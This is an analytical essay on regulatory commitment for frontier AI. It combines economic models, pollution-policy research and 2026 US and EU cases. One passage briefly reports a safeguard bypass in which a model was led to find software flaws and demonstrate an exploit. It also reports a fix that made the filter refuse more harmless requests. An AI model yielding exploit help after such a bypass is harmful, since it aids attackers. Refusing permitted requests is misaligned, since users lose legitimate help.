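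It also has only one country. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a regulator that can delay the leading developer by only about a year before a rival would catch up. If foreign competition limited stringency in the original market to 3, both the tightening and the softening regulator would want more than that, so both would set 3 and have seven developers. Lancieri and colleagues expect countries' AI rules to remain fragmented, with occasional bursts of cooperation, so this limit could move whenever another government changed its policy.

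An accident could suddenly change the regulator's starting point, *S0*. If it raised *S0* by 2.5 in the original market, the tightening regulator would end up with four developers and a stringency of 6. The softening regulator would end up with 2.67 developers and a stringency of 7.33, because it would tighten further each time a developer left. When the industry shrinks, a regulator that softens its rules as the industry grows can therefore end up the stricter of the two. The model leaves out how the number of developers affects the chance of an accident.

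Unlike Fudenberg and Koh's model, this one does not include time. It assumes that developers and the regulator reach an equilibrium, but in a fast-moving industry they might never do so. When the market grew from 10 to 12, eight developers could have entered at a stringency of 4 before the tightening regulator raised it to 4.5. Each would then lose 0.5. The model assumes that some would leave, but developers that had already paid for their data centres might stay.

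## Does a regulator that cannot commit regulate too much or too little?

A regulator that cannot commit sets its rules after developers have invested, and it can regulate too much or too little. If stricter rules reduce the number of developers, it over-regulates when society would gain from having more of them and under-regulates when society would be better off with fewer. If stricter rules attract developers, both results reverse. Research on pollution taxes is mostly consistent with this, but in some models a regulator facing a few large firms does better without commitment.

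### A regulator's temptation

The worked model still has the entry curve *n* = 10 − *e*·*s*. The regulator now also has a payoff, which it tries to make as large as possible:

*v*·*n* − (*s* − 4)²/2.

The first term is the value of having *n* developers, where *v* is the social value of one more. The second is the loss from setting stringency above or below 4, the level the regulator would choose if its rules had no effect on entry. Developers skip worthwhile safety work when stringency is below 4, and do safety work that costs more than it is worth when stringency is above 4.

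Under discretion, the regulator decides after developers have entered. It can no longer change *n*, so it considers only the second term and sets *s* = 4. Developers foresee this, and 10 − 4*e* of them enter.

Under commitment, the regulator chooses first and knows that developers will respond. One more unit of stringency changes *n* by −*e*, which is worth −*v*·*e*. A small increase in *s* therefore changes the payoff at the rate −*v*·*e* − (*s* − 4). The best level is where this rate is zero:

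*s* = 4 − *v*·*e*.

The regulator without commitment misses this level by *v*·*e*. It over-regulates if *v*·*e* is positive and under-regulates if it is negative.

| *v* | *e* | Discretion: *s*, *n* | Payoff | Commitment: *s*, *n* | Payoff | Error under discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4, 6 | 6 | 3, 7 | 6.5 | Over-regulates |
| −1 | 1 | 4, 6 | −6 | 5, 5 | −5.5 | Under-regulates |
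| 1 | −1 | 4, 14 | 14 | 5, 15 | 14.5 | Under-regulates |
| −1 | −1 | 4, 14 | −14 | 3, 13 | −13.5 | Over-regulates |

When *v* and *e* are both 1, the regulator would like to promise a stringency of 3. Seven developers would enter if they believed it. But once they had entered, the regulator could raise its payoff from 6.5 to 7 by setting stringency at 4, and each developer would lose 1. Developers expect this, so only six enter and the regulator's payoff is 6. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, meaning that the regulator no longer wants to carry out the plan that was best to announce.

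If *v* is −1 instead, the regulator would like to limit the industry to five developers by promising a stringency of 5. Once five have entered, however, it would prefer to relax the stringency to 4, and each developer would earn 1. A sixth company anticipates this and enters, much as people build on a flood plain because they expect a dam.

When *e* is negative, developers profit from strict rules because customers trust approved models. If *v* is 1, a believable promise to set strictness at 5 would attract fifteen developers, but the regulator would then prefer to lower it to 4. Customers would trust the models less and each developer would lose 1, so developers in this case fear that the rules will weaken.

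### How large is the error?

A regulator that can commit takes into account the social value of another developer times the slope of the entry curve, which is the number of developers that one more unit of stringency adds (−*e* here). A regulator that cannot commit ignores this product, so its rules are too weak if the product is positive and too strict if it is negative. This holds for other numbers too, as long as developers foresee what the regulator will do and the regulator's payoff along the entry curve has a single peak.

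A regulator that cannot commit loses (*v*·*e*)²/2, which is tiny when entry barely responds to the rules. With *v* = 1 and *e* = 0.1, stringency is off by 0.1 and the regulator loses 0.005. Commitment might therefore matter little for a licence that required only tests and paperwork, and more for one that could delay a model for months.

The value of another developer can matter even more. In the invented example, the newcomer was worth 3 or −5 to society, depending on how much danger it added. When *e* is 1, a regulator that can commit would choose a level of 1 if the newcomer is worth 3, and 9 if it is worth −5. A regulator that cannot commit would choose 4 in both cases, which is too much in the first and too little in the second. Since nobody knows whether *v* is positive or negative for frontier AI, nobody can say whether an uncommitted AI regulator would regulate too much or too little,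 even if strict rules clearly keep developers out.

The error also depends on how the regulator responds to the size of the industry. If the target is *S0* + *θn* instead of 4, as in the earlier example of the tightening and softening regulators, the error becomes *v*·*e*/(1 + *θe*)². With *v* = *e* = 1, the tightening regulator would have committed to 3.36 and the softening one to 2.22. The softening regulator's error is larger because mild rules attract developers, and with more developers it wants milder rules anyway, so it gives up less by promising them.

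### Pollution taxes set before and after entry

Xu and Lee directly compare the two regimes in a model market with one state-owned firm and free entry for private firms. The government sets the pollution tax either before or after private firms decide whether to enter. A higher tax keeps firms out, so *e* is positive.

The answer depends on what economists call the shadow cost of public funds. Most taxes discourage some useful activity, so a dollar of revenue from a pollution tax is worth more than a dollar if it lets the government cut another tax. The table uses economists' formulas with an entry cost of 1/150.

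| Extra value of a dollar of revenue | Tax set before entry | Private firms | Tax set after entry | Private firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 4.5 | 0.40 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 4.3 | 0.41 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.42 | 3.3 |

If revenue has no extra value, a government that cannot commit sets the tax too low and too many firms enter. A new firm in this market takes much of its business from the others, so *v* is negative. If a dollar of revenue is worth an extra dollar, the government taxes firms too heavily after they enter, so fewer enter. Another firm is then a net gain, partly because it pays tax. The tax switches from too low to too high at an extra value of exactly 50 cents, where the outcomes with and without commitment are the same. At any other value, setting the tax before firms enter gives higher welfare.

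The two errors match the first two rows of the worked model's table. An AI licence is mainly meant for safety, so revenue probably matters little. But a regulator funded by fines and fees would have a similar reason to take more from developers that could no longer leave.

*Commitment in Environmental Policy as an Entry-Deterrence Tool*, by Espínola-Arredondo and Muñoz-García, models a government that chooses between a flexible emission fee, which it can adjust later, and an inflexible one. Only the inflexible fee can deter a newcomer, because a newcomer expects the government to adjust a flexible fee after entry. The drawback of deterrence is that the fee stays strict over time. The government should commit if the benefit of a cleaner environment outweighs the loss from this strictness. Otherwise, it does better to stay flexible and accept the entry.

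Here the committed policy is the stricter one, as in the worked model when another developer is a net loss. In *Why do firms oppose entry-deterring policies?*, Espínola-Arredondo and Muñoz-García (2014) find that an established firm sometimes prefers to face a competitor when deterring entry would take a very strict fee. Similarly, an AI developer that would benefit from having fewer rivals might still lobby against a binding strict licence, because the licence's burden on it could outweigh that benefit.

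### Why discretion sometimes wins

In the worked model, a regulator that can commit never does worse than one that can't. It could always announce a stringency of 4 and get the same result, so it announces a different level only if that is better.

According to Dijkstra, discretion can produce a better outcome than commitment only if two conditions hold. First, commitment must fall short of the best possible outcome, as it often does when a government has one tool for two problems. Second, firms must be large enough to influence the policy through their earlier actions. A committed government cannot then copy the discretionary outcome, because that outcome depends on firms' efforts to influence its policy.

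The worked model meets the condition about tools, since the regulator uses stringency to manage both safety and the number of developers. With *v* = −1 and *e* = 1, a one-off entry fee of 1 would limit the industry to five developers while leaving stringency at 4. The payoff would be −5, better than the −5.5 from commitment alone, and the regulator would have no reason to change the rules later. But the model does not meet the condition about influence, because the regulator sets stringency at 4 whatever any one company does. That assumption is doubtful for frontier AI, which has few developers.

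*Does Government Precommitment Promote Environmental Innovation?* (Petrakis and Xepapadeas, 1998) shows how a large firm can influence a tax. The firm is a monopoly, which keeps its price high by selling too little. When the government cannot commit to a tax in advance, the firm first invests in cleaner production, then the government sets a tax on emissions, and then the firm decides how much to sell. The government wants less pollution but also more output, and the tax is its only tool for both.

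Suppose each unit of pollution does 4 in harm and the market's size in the formula is 10. If each product causes 2 units of pollution, the government sets the tax at 3. If the firm has cut pollution to 1.5 units per product, its low output becomes the more pressing problem and the tax falls to 1.33. At 1 unit, the government would pay the firm a subsidy of 2. The firm therefore cleans up more than it would under a fixed tax, to lower the tax.

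In the 1998 model, pollution falls and customers gain when the government can't commit, but the firm spends so much on clean technology that society would have been better off with commitment. Petrakis and Xepapadeas suspected that this result depended on their assumption that every unit of pollution does the same harm. *To Commit or Not to Commit*, their later paper, supports this. A monopoly or a small group of firms faces lower taxes, invests more and produces higher welfare when the government can't commit. With many firms, commitment is better, though the difference between the regimes vanishes as the number of firms grows without limit.

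Those results take the number of firms as given. *Welfare Enhancing Time Consistent Environmental Policies in fixed-numbers and free-entry Oligopolies* (Basak, Petrakis and Xepapadeas, 2025) allows free entry and finds that discretion can still give more innovation and higher welfare under some conditions, even though more firms enter. It is the closest published challenge to the worked model, because entry responds to the policy in both. In the paper, however, firms' investments also affect the tax, so its result does not come only from the tax's effect on entry.

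These models make it no easier to predict whether a regulator that cannot commit will regulate too much or too little. *Environmental Regulation with and without Commitment under Long Term Investments* (Nicolaï, 2026) finds that a government that can commit sets a higher tax than one that cannot if strategic effects lead firms to invest less. Otherwise, its tax can be higher or lower.

When discretion outperforms commitment, the commitment is often of a crude kind. In the earlier pollution example, the firm's expansion would raise its best tax from 4 to 5. Suppose the expansion costs 9.5 and is worth 9 to society. At a fixed tax of 4, the firm would gain 10 from expanding, so it would go ahead. A government committed to a single tax has to set it just above 4.25 to stop the expansion, which also reduces the firm's output below the best level. Without commitment, the tax stays at 4, and the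 firm holds back because it knows the tax would rise if it expanded.

Dijkstra notes that a government could do equally well by committing to a tax that depends on whether the firm expands. A licence could likewise have conditions that tighten by a stated amount when a developer passes a stated size. Much of the advantage of discretion in these examples comes from responding to what firms do, and a regulator can promise its responses in advance if it can foresee what it will need to respond to.

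### Why the result changes for a licence

Most of the results in favour of discretion concern taxes, but a safety licence sets a standard. Moner-Colonques and Rubio (2015), in *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Environmental Policy*, show that using a standard instead of a tax can reverse the result. They study the same kind of monopoly and let the government either tax emissions or limit them. In their numerical example, each extra unit of pollution does more harm than the one before.

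| Policy | Clean investment | Share of the best possible welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment, with a tax or a limit | 16.68 | 93.61% |
| Discretion with a tax | 20.82 | 98.74% |
| Discretion with a limit | 14.00 | 89.79% |

A tax and an emissions limit have the same effect if the government can commit to them. If it can't, it responds to a firm's cleanup by lowering the tax or tightening the limit. A firm that faces a limit therefore invests less in cleanup, and the government lets it emit 14.00 units, compared with 11.47 under commitment.

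A regulator that cannot commit under-regulates with either tool, since the tax also drops, from 41.70 to 30.62. Yet welfare rises with one tool and falls with the other. Under-regulation means only that the policy is less strict, and a less strict policy does not always lower welfare once firms can adjust their investments.

If each unit of pollution does the same harm, an emissions limit can fail badly when the regulator cannot commit to it. The regulator then permits one more unit of emissions for every unit the firm does not clean up, so the firm cleans up nothing. In another example from Moner-Colonques and Rubio, welfare reaches 50.01 percent of the best possible level without commitment and 92.23 percent with it.

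One argument for discretion is that a regulator can learn from what firms choose to do. D'Amato and Dijkstra test this argument with a firm that knows how expensive its new clean technology will be to run and a regulator that doesn't. If the regulator waits to see whether the firm invests, it should learn something about that cost. But they find that the regulator gains little from this information under an emission quota, because the quota penalizes investment. Commitment is generally better with quotas and discretion with taxes, except for certain ranges of investment cost.

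An AI developer could face the same disincentive. Suppose it spends 10 on a tool that makes each outside safety test cheaper. At the present number of tests, the tool would save it 15. If the regulator responds by requiring so many more tests that the saving falls to 5, the developer loses 5 by building the tool. It might still build the tool if it expected rivals to do so, or it might build the tool and not reveal that it works. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to keep up with the "state of the art". This requirement could discourage safety research in the same way, though it also lets developers benefit from each other's discoveries.

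### Hold-up from both sides

A *hold-up problem* arises when one party must make an investment it cannot recover, and another party can then change the terms. The investor foresees this and invests less, or nothing. A developer can fear that the new terms will be too strict, or count on them being too lenient, and each expectation discourages different investments.

Suppose a company can build a data centre for 100. The models trained there will earn it 130 under the announced rules but only 90 if the regulator tightens them. Once the centre is built, the company can resell it for only 20, so it will keep operating even under the tighter rules. But it won't build the centre in the first place if it thinks the chance of tightening is above 75 percent. The seventh developer in the worked model stays out for the same reason.

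Dijkstra points out that firms expecting stricter rules may hurry to get projects approved while the lenient rules still apply. If a new AI law exempted models already in training, a developer that expected the law would have a reason to start its next training run early. Whether expected tightening reduces investment or brings it forward depends partly on how the new rules treat existing projects.

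When developers expect the regulator to be lenient, the main harm is that they invest less in safety. Suppose a better way to monitor models costs a developer 10 and would save it 25 in compliance costs if the regulator enforced a strict rule. The developer will invest only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 40 percent. If most developers think the chance is lower, few will prepare, and the regulator will have a reason to relax the rule, as with Europe's planned ban on new combustion-engine cars.

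Climate policy has the same difficulty. A high carbon tax encourages firms to invest in low-carbon technology. But Hepburn, Helm and Mash (2004), in *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation*, argue that once firms have invested, the government can cut the tax to lower energy prices or win votes. They propose handing the decision to a separate institution, an idea they take from monetary policy.

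Leniency can also encourage a firm to grow too much. In the pollution example, a firm's expansion raises the best limit on its output from 4 to 5. If the government adjusts the limit afterwards, expanding is worth 13.5 to the firm but causes 4.5 of extra harm to others. If the expansion costs 12, the firm gains 1.5 while society as a whole loses 3. With the limit fixed at 4, expanding would be worth only 8 to the firm, so it would not expand. Dijkstra's real-world example is Schiphol airport, which grew past its noise quota.

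Dijkstra gives another Dutch case that is closer to licensing. Until March 1993, a company could get a licence to build a plant before it had the environmental licence to run it. By starting construction, it could put pressure on the environmental department, because refusing the environmental licence would waste the investment. A new law required the authorities to coordinate the two licences. An AI developer that builds a data centre before it applies for permission to train a model is in a similar position. A development licence helps only if the regulator decides on it before the developer has spent most of the money.

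Hold-up gives developers a reason to want a regulator that keeps its word. Laufer and colleagues note that the two firms in their model would pay for a binding rule, up to the profit it adds, which was 0.125 for the pair in the earlier example. They would pay less for a rule that might not last.

### How far does pollution resemble catastrophic AI risk?

The comparison works best for the order of events, since factory owners also invest before governments revise the rules. The reasoning behind *v*·*e* depends on little more than that order. Results that depend on the shape of the harm or the choice between taxes and limits are harder to carry over.

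In the pollution models, the government usually knows how much harm each unit does. A regulator of frontier AI does not know how much harm a model will do, and developers may disagree with its estimate. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows that a pollution-style tax then fails. Suppose a model would earn its developer 30 and could do 1,000 in harm. The regulator puts the chance of that harm at 5 percent and the developer at 1 percent. If the developer has to pay for any damage, it expects to pay 10 and releases the model, although the regulator expects 50 in harm. A higher tax could correct for the developer's optimism only if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was. A catastrophe could also bankrupt the developer before it had paid for the damage.

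Guerreiro and colleagues recommend two decisions instead of a tax. The regulator first approves the AI model or orders a limited trial, and after a trial it allows full release or withdraws the model. Britain's financial regulator has let firms run similar trials on small groups of customers since 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have followed. The finding supports licences over taxes for AI, so the pollution results in favour of discretionary taxes are less relevant. But the analysis assumes a single developer that has already designed its product, so it leaves out how the prospect of withdrawal affects a developer's decision to build one.

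Another difference is how much the regulator has yet to learn. Commitment has no downside in the worked model because nobody learns anything after the rules are set. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) measures the harm that can result when a regulator must fix a rule before it knows how well safety research will work. The study considers a baseline technology and twelve alternatives, which differ in, for example, whether safety methods carry over to stronger models. It looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case *regret*, the extra chance of catastrophe compared with the best rule for the technology that turns out to exist.

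For example, suppose a mild rule would leave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if safety methods carry over and 50 percent if they don't, while a strict rule would leave 20 percent and 30 percent. The mild rule's worst regret is 20 percentage points and the strict rule's is 10, so a regulator minimizing its worst regret commits to the strict one. If the methods do carry over, that commitment has added 10 points to the chance of catastrophe. A regulator that could wait to find out would avoid this increase, but it would face the problems of time inconsistency. With stakes this high, learning whether the methods carry over could easily be worth more than attracting or deterring one more developer.

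Some rules may work even if the regulator cannot commit to them. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that wants to expand a risky technology more than society does, when expansion cannot be undone. The firm and the regulator both learn about the danger as the technology grows and as time passes, but the firm may know more. The regulator can cap how far the technology may expand by each date and adjust the cap as it learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result across everything the firm might privately know and all the ways the model allows its interests to differ from society's. It is the only such policy that the regulator would never want to replace later.

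The cap avoids time inconsistency because at each date it allows exactly what the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. Under other policies, the regulator can have reason to change course. A firm might slow down or speed up to influence the next rule, the regulator might rule out a danger that had justified the policy, or it might lose the will to act once the technology has grown. But the model covers only a single firm that is already in the market. If other companies stayed out because they expected tight caps, a regulator that chose the best cap at each date would still ignore that effect, and the error of *v*·*e* would remain.

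Finally, the pollution models mostly assume that a regulator with discretion is free to do what it thinks best. Callander doubts that this will stay true for AI. Policymakers could avoid a political fight over an established technology by regulating early, but they don't yet know what the right rules for AI are. By the time they do, the industry may be strong enough to block those rules. Callander cites the crypto industry, which used the wealth of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

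Political pressure can make the error smaller or larger. Suppose the regulator in the worked model wants to set stringency at 4 after developers have entered, but lobbying holds it to 3. If *v* and *e* are both 1, seven developers enter and the payoff is 6.5, the same as commitment would have achieved. Stronger lobbying that held stringency to 1 would reduce the payoff to 4.5, below the 6 the regulator would get without lobbying. If *v* is −1, even the weaker lobbying lowers the payoff, from −6 to −7.5, because it attracts a seventh developer when six were already too many.

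## How firmly are AI regulators bound, and what would bind them?

Governments can still change AI rules after developers have invested, and in the summer of 2026 both the United States and the European Union did. The US cut off access to one company's newest models within hours, and the EU postponed a set of duties six days before they were due to apply. Two proposed federal laws would make sudden tightening harder but do less to prevent leniency.

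### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one AI model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, for defending computer systems. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

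The Commerce Department issued the order under export control law. It used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). Such a letter takes effect without public consultation. Commerce had sent them fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but it had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The licence required was an export licence, with no published safety conditions that a developer could have planned for.

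The order's legal basis was shaky. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China, yet its order barred all foreign nationals. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Inside the United States, export rules apply when a company "releases" technology to a foreigner, but someone who types a question into Fable never receives the model itself. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

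The two sides disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

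Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos to over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

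The government's decision to tighten its rules after the investment does not prove over-regulation in the economic sense, because the government had learned something new. Even a government able to bind itself might have promised in advance to suspend any model with a serious bypass, though it would have had to define "serious". Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to suspend a model, nearly all new releases would stop. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. Other developers therefore learned that the government could withdraw a new model within hours, but they did not learn how to avoid this.

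Besides agreeing to a repair, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside them and computing power for their research. Some of these promises extended older cooperation, so the suspension may not have caused all of them. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that the risk of another shutdown could have hindered the sale.

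### Europe's extra sixteen months

The EU loosened its rules by passing a law. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted the regulation under the EU treaty's article on the internal market, and it took effect on 27 July.

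The lawmakers' reasons were mostly administrative. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise those companies. The lawmakers argued that keeping the original date therefore risked making compliance significantly more expensive.

Frontier developers gained little from this because, as the law firm Steptoe points out, the law left the duties for general-purpose models in place. It also tightened the AI Act by banning systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The case is therefore only indirect evidence about frontier licensing, but it suggests that a date in a statute should not be treated as a firm promise.

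The delay helped unprepared companies most. Suppose two companies each need a year and €400,000 to comply. One started in August 2025 and finished on time. The other did nothing and can now wait until December 2026 to start. If lawmakers postpone the duties again, it may never have to pay. The more companies wait, the stronger the case for another delay, as with Europe's planned ban on new combustion-engine cars.

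An exemption for existing products adds to this effect. If a company lawfully puts the first unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling that system afterward without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The postponement gives companies 16 more months to launch stand-alone systems that qualify for the exemption.

### Who could switch off a frontier model?

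Two proposals would replace improvised orders like the June letter with a defined power. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and Anthropic's draft bill followed in October.

| | June 2026 letter | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
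| Trigger | A national security concern, with no published standard | Imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | Imminent risk of harm on the same scale |
| Role of the courts | None beforehand; a lawsuit followed | Review after the order | Approval before the order |

Under the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order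 could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge of the federal district court in Washington before it could suspend a model. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, no other department, agency or official could suspend one.

A single provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could have covered the whole June suspension, if the Secretary had determined that Fable posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's draft, the suspension could not have begun until a judge agreed. Officials might still get around the FRONTIER Act by citing a different danger, because the Act bans them from using other powers only for restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk.

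Charlie Bullock commented that the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which fits this comparison, since a government that needs a judge's permission has less power than one that doesn't. Critics also object that the required level of harm is high and that the draft's author is a company it would regulate. The first objection applies equally to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same figures. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

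Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", and Bullock said it was "more than other frontier labs have done", The Straits Times reported. Neither remark explains why a judge should decide first. The June letter is a better argument for that, because it arrived without a published standard while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over an earlier blacklisting. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism.

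Whether the government should need a court's approval before suspending a model depends partly on how often the government is wrong. Suppose a court needs a week to decide. If a dangerous model has a 2 percent chance each day of causing $1 billion in damage, leaving it running for the week costs $132 million on average. Suspending a safe model that earns $300 million a month costs $70 million in sales over the same week. Requiring approval first is then better only if the government is wrong nearly twice as often as it is right. If the damage would be $10 billion, the government would have to be wrong about 19 times as often as it is right.

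A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also require developers to build the technical means to shut down or slow their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Without those means, a developer might not be able to carry out an order in time.

### What could make a promise believable?

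A legislature can bind an agency more easily than it can bind itself. The table compares measures that could make a regulator's promise to developers more credible.

| Device | What it binds | Who can undo it | Error it mainly corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in statute | Which developers an agency may regulate | The legislature | Over-regulation |
| Court approval | The government's power to halt a model | The legislature | Over-regulation |
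| Independent agency with a narrow mandate | Politicians' influence over stringency | The legislature, or whoever appoints the agency's leaders | Either, depending on the mandate |
| Licence of fixed length | The licence's conditions until it expires | The legislature | Over-regulation |
| Scheduled reviews | When the rules change | The legislature, or the agency if it may act between reviews | Either, but weakly |
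| Legal protection for compliant developers | Courts and people who sue | The legislature | Over-regulation |
| Mandatory insurance | Developers, through their premiums | The legislature | Under-regulation |

Most of these devices stop a regulator from tightening its rules. That helps if *v*·*e* in the worked model is positive, but not if it is negative, because the regulator is then tempted to relax them.

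The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bind the official in charge more tightly on which developers are covered than on how strict the rules are. The official could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The official would have to consider an increase every two years, and any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication. A small developer could therefore be confident that only Congress, or its own growth, would bring it under the rules. But if new methods made dangerous models possible with less computing power, the official could not extend the rules to cover them. The official could update the minimum requirements for safety frameworks at any time and would have to review them every year, so a covered developer would still not know how strict the rules would become.

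The government could commit to a level of stringency by delegating the decision to an independent agency. When *v* and *e* are both 1 in the worked model, the government would like to promise a stringency of 3 but later prefers 4. An agency whose own target is 3 would have no reason to break that promise. If *v* were −1, the agency would need a target of 5. Hepburn and colleagues proposed this kind of delegation for carbon taxes. It works only if the government knows what target the agency should have, which depends on the sign of *v*, and nobody knows that sign for frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act would not create an independent agency, because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who writes the rules.

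A fixed-length licence has to last long enough for a developer to recover its investment. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and runs for four years, earning 40 a year under today's conditions and 10 under stricter ones. If the developer expects the rules to tighten as soon as its licence expires, it expects to earn 70 over the four years with a one-year licence and 100 with a two-year licence, just enough to break even. But the longer licence stops the regulator from responding to a new danger for two years, unless the regulator keeps an emergency power.

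Expiry dates can protect either the regulator or the developer, depending on which of them benefits from inaction. A developer whose licence expires has to stop unless the regulator renews it, whereas a developer suspended under the FRONTIER Act can resume when the order expires unless the Secretary acts again.

Congress has considered a time-limited promise too. A discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would override state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, unless Congress renewed the provision (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three years is short for a developer with decade-long computing contracts. Obernolte called the progress of his AI bills "frustratingly slow", but slowness has one advantage here, because a Congress that struggles to pass a law will also struggle to repeal it.

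Legal protection works through the courts instead of the regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed letting developers opt into certification by private bodies overseen by government, in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This would limit the risk that a court would impose a previously unannounced standard of care after a model's release. It could also make developers less careful, as Rogers's findings on medical devices suggest.

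Mandatory insurance, which Trout recommends, has the opposite effect. An insurer may have to pay for a developer's carelessness, so it has a reason to raise a careless developer's premium even when the government is reluctant to act. But a policy with a limit of $5 billion gives the insurer no reason to care whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $1 trillion. Insurance also doesn't guarantee the developer stable costs if the insurer can change the premium every year.

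Letting someone other than the federal regulator enforce the rules is another protection against leniency. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opted in could seek penalties for breaches of its reporting and verification duties even if federal officials chose not to, but they could not suspend a model. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could still decide not to act.

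### Why keep some discretion?

The strictest promises would be unwise for a technology that regulators are still learning about. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic, the US and British governments and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. Yet the bypass that worried the US government became known within three days of release. A regulator that had promised not to reconsider a model once it had passed its tests could not have responded to this bypass, whether or not it deserved a response.

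A limited release, such as the trial that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, lets a regulator learn before the stakes are high. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of a hidden flaw, and would be worth 100 to society if safe but do 400 in harm if flawed. Releasing it to everyone at once would lose 50 on average (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50), so a cautious regulator would refuse.

Suppose the developer first releases the model to a tenth of its users. This trial loses 5 on average. If it always reveals any flaw, the regulator extends the release only when the model is safe, which adds 0.7 × 90 = 63 and brings the total to 58. The trial is worth allowing only because the regulator can stop the release afterwards, so discretion can help a developer get onto the market. If the trial reveals only half of all flaws, the total falls to 4. A trial among trusted users might reveal almost nothing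 about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

Something like staged release already happens. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Mythos went to selected partners before and after the suspension, and that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The limits were requests and case-by-case approvals, so a developer could not tell in advance how long a stage would last or what would end it.

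That uncertainty can discourage the experiments a regulator wants to learn from. Suppose each test costs a developer 5 and succeeds half the time, and approval is worth 12. If one success is enough, the developer expects to gain 0.5 × 12 − 5 = 1, so it runs the test. After a success, the regulator might ask for a second one. The developer would agree, because it would again expect to gain 1 and cannot recover the cost of the first test. But a developer that foresees the second demand expects to lose 4.5 overall, so it never runs the first test. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, studied a regulator that relies on a firm to pay for experiments, and found that the best approval rule lowers the approval threshold over time to keep the firm from giving up. The regulator must be able to commit to that rule, because it would later prefer a higher threshold.

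### Promising a procedure or a trigger

A regulator can keep some flexibility and still be predictable if it commits to how it will decide, or to what will make it act. The European Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus included a trigger of the second kind. The high-risk duties would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready (12 months for systems built into products), and no later than the dates that eventually became law. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) replaced the trigger with those dates.

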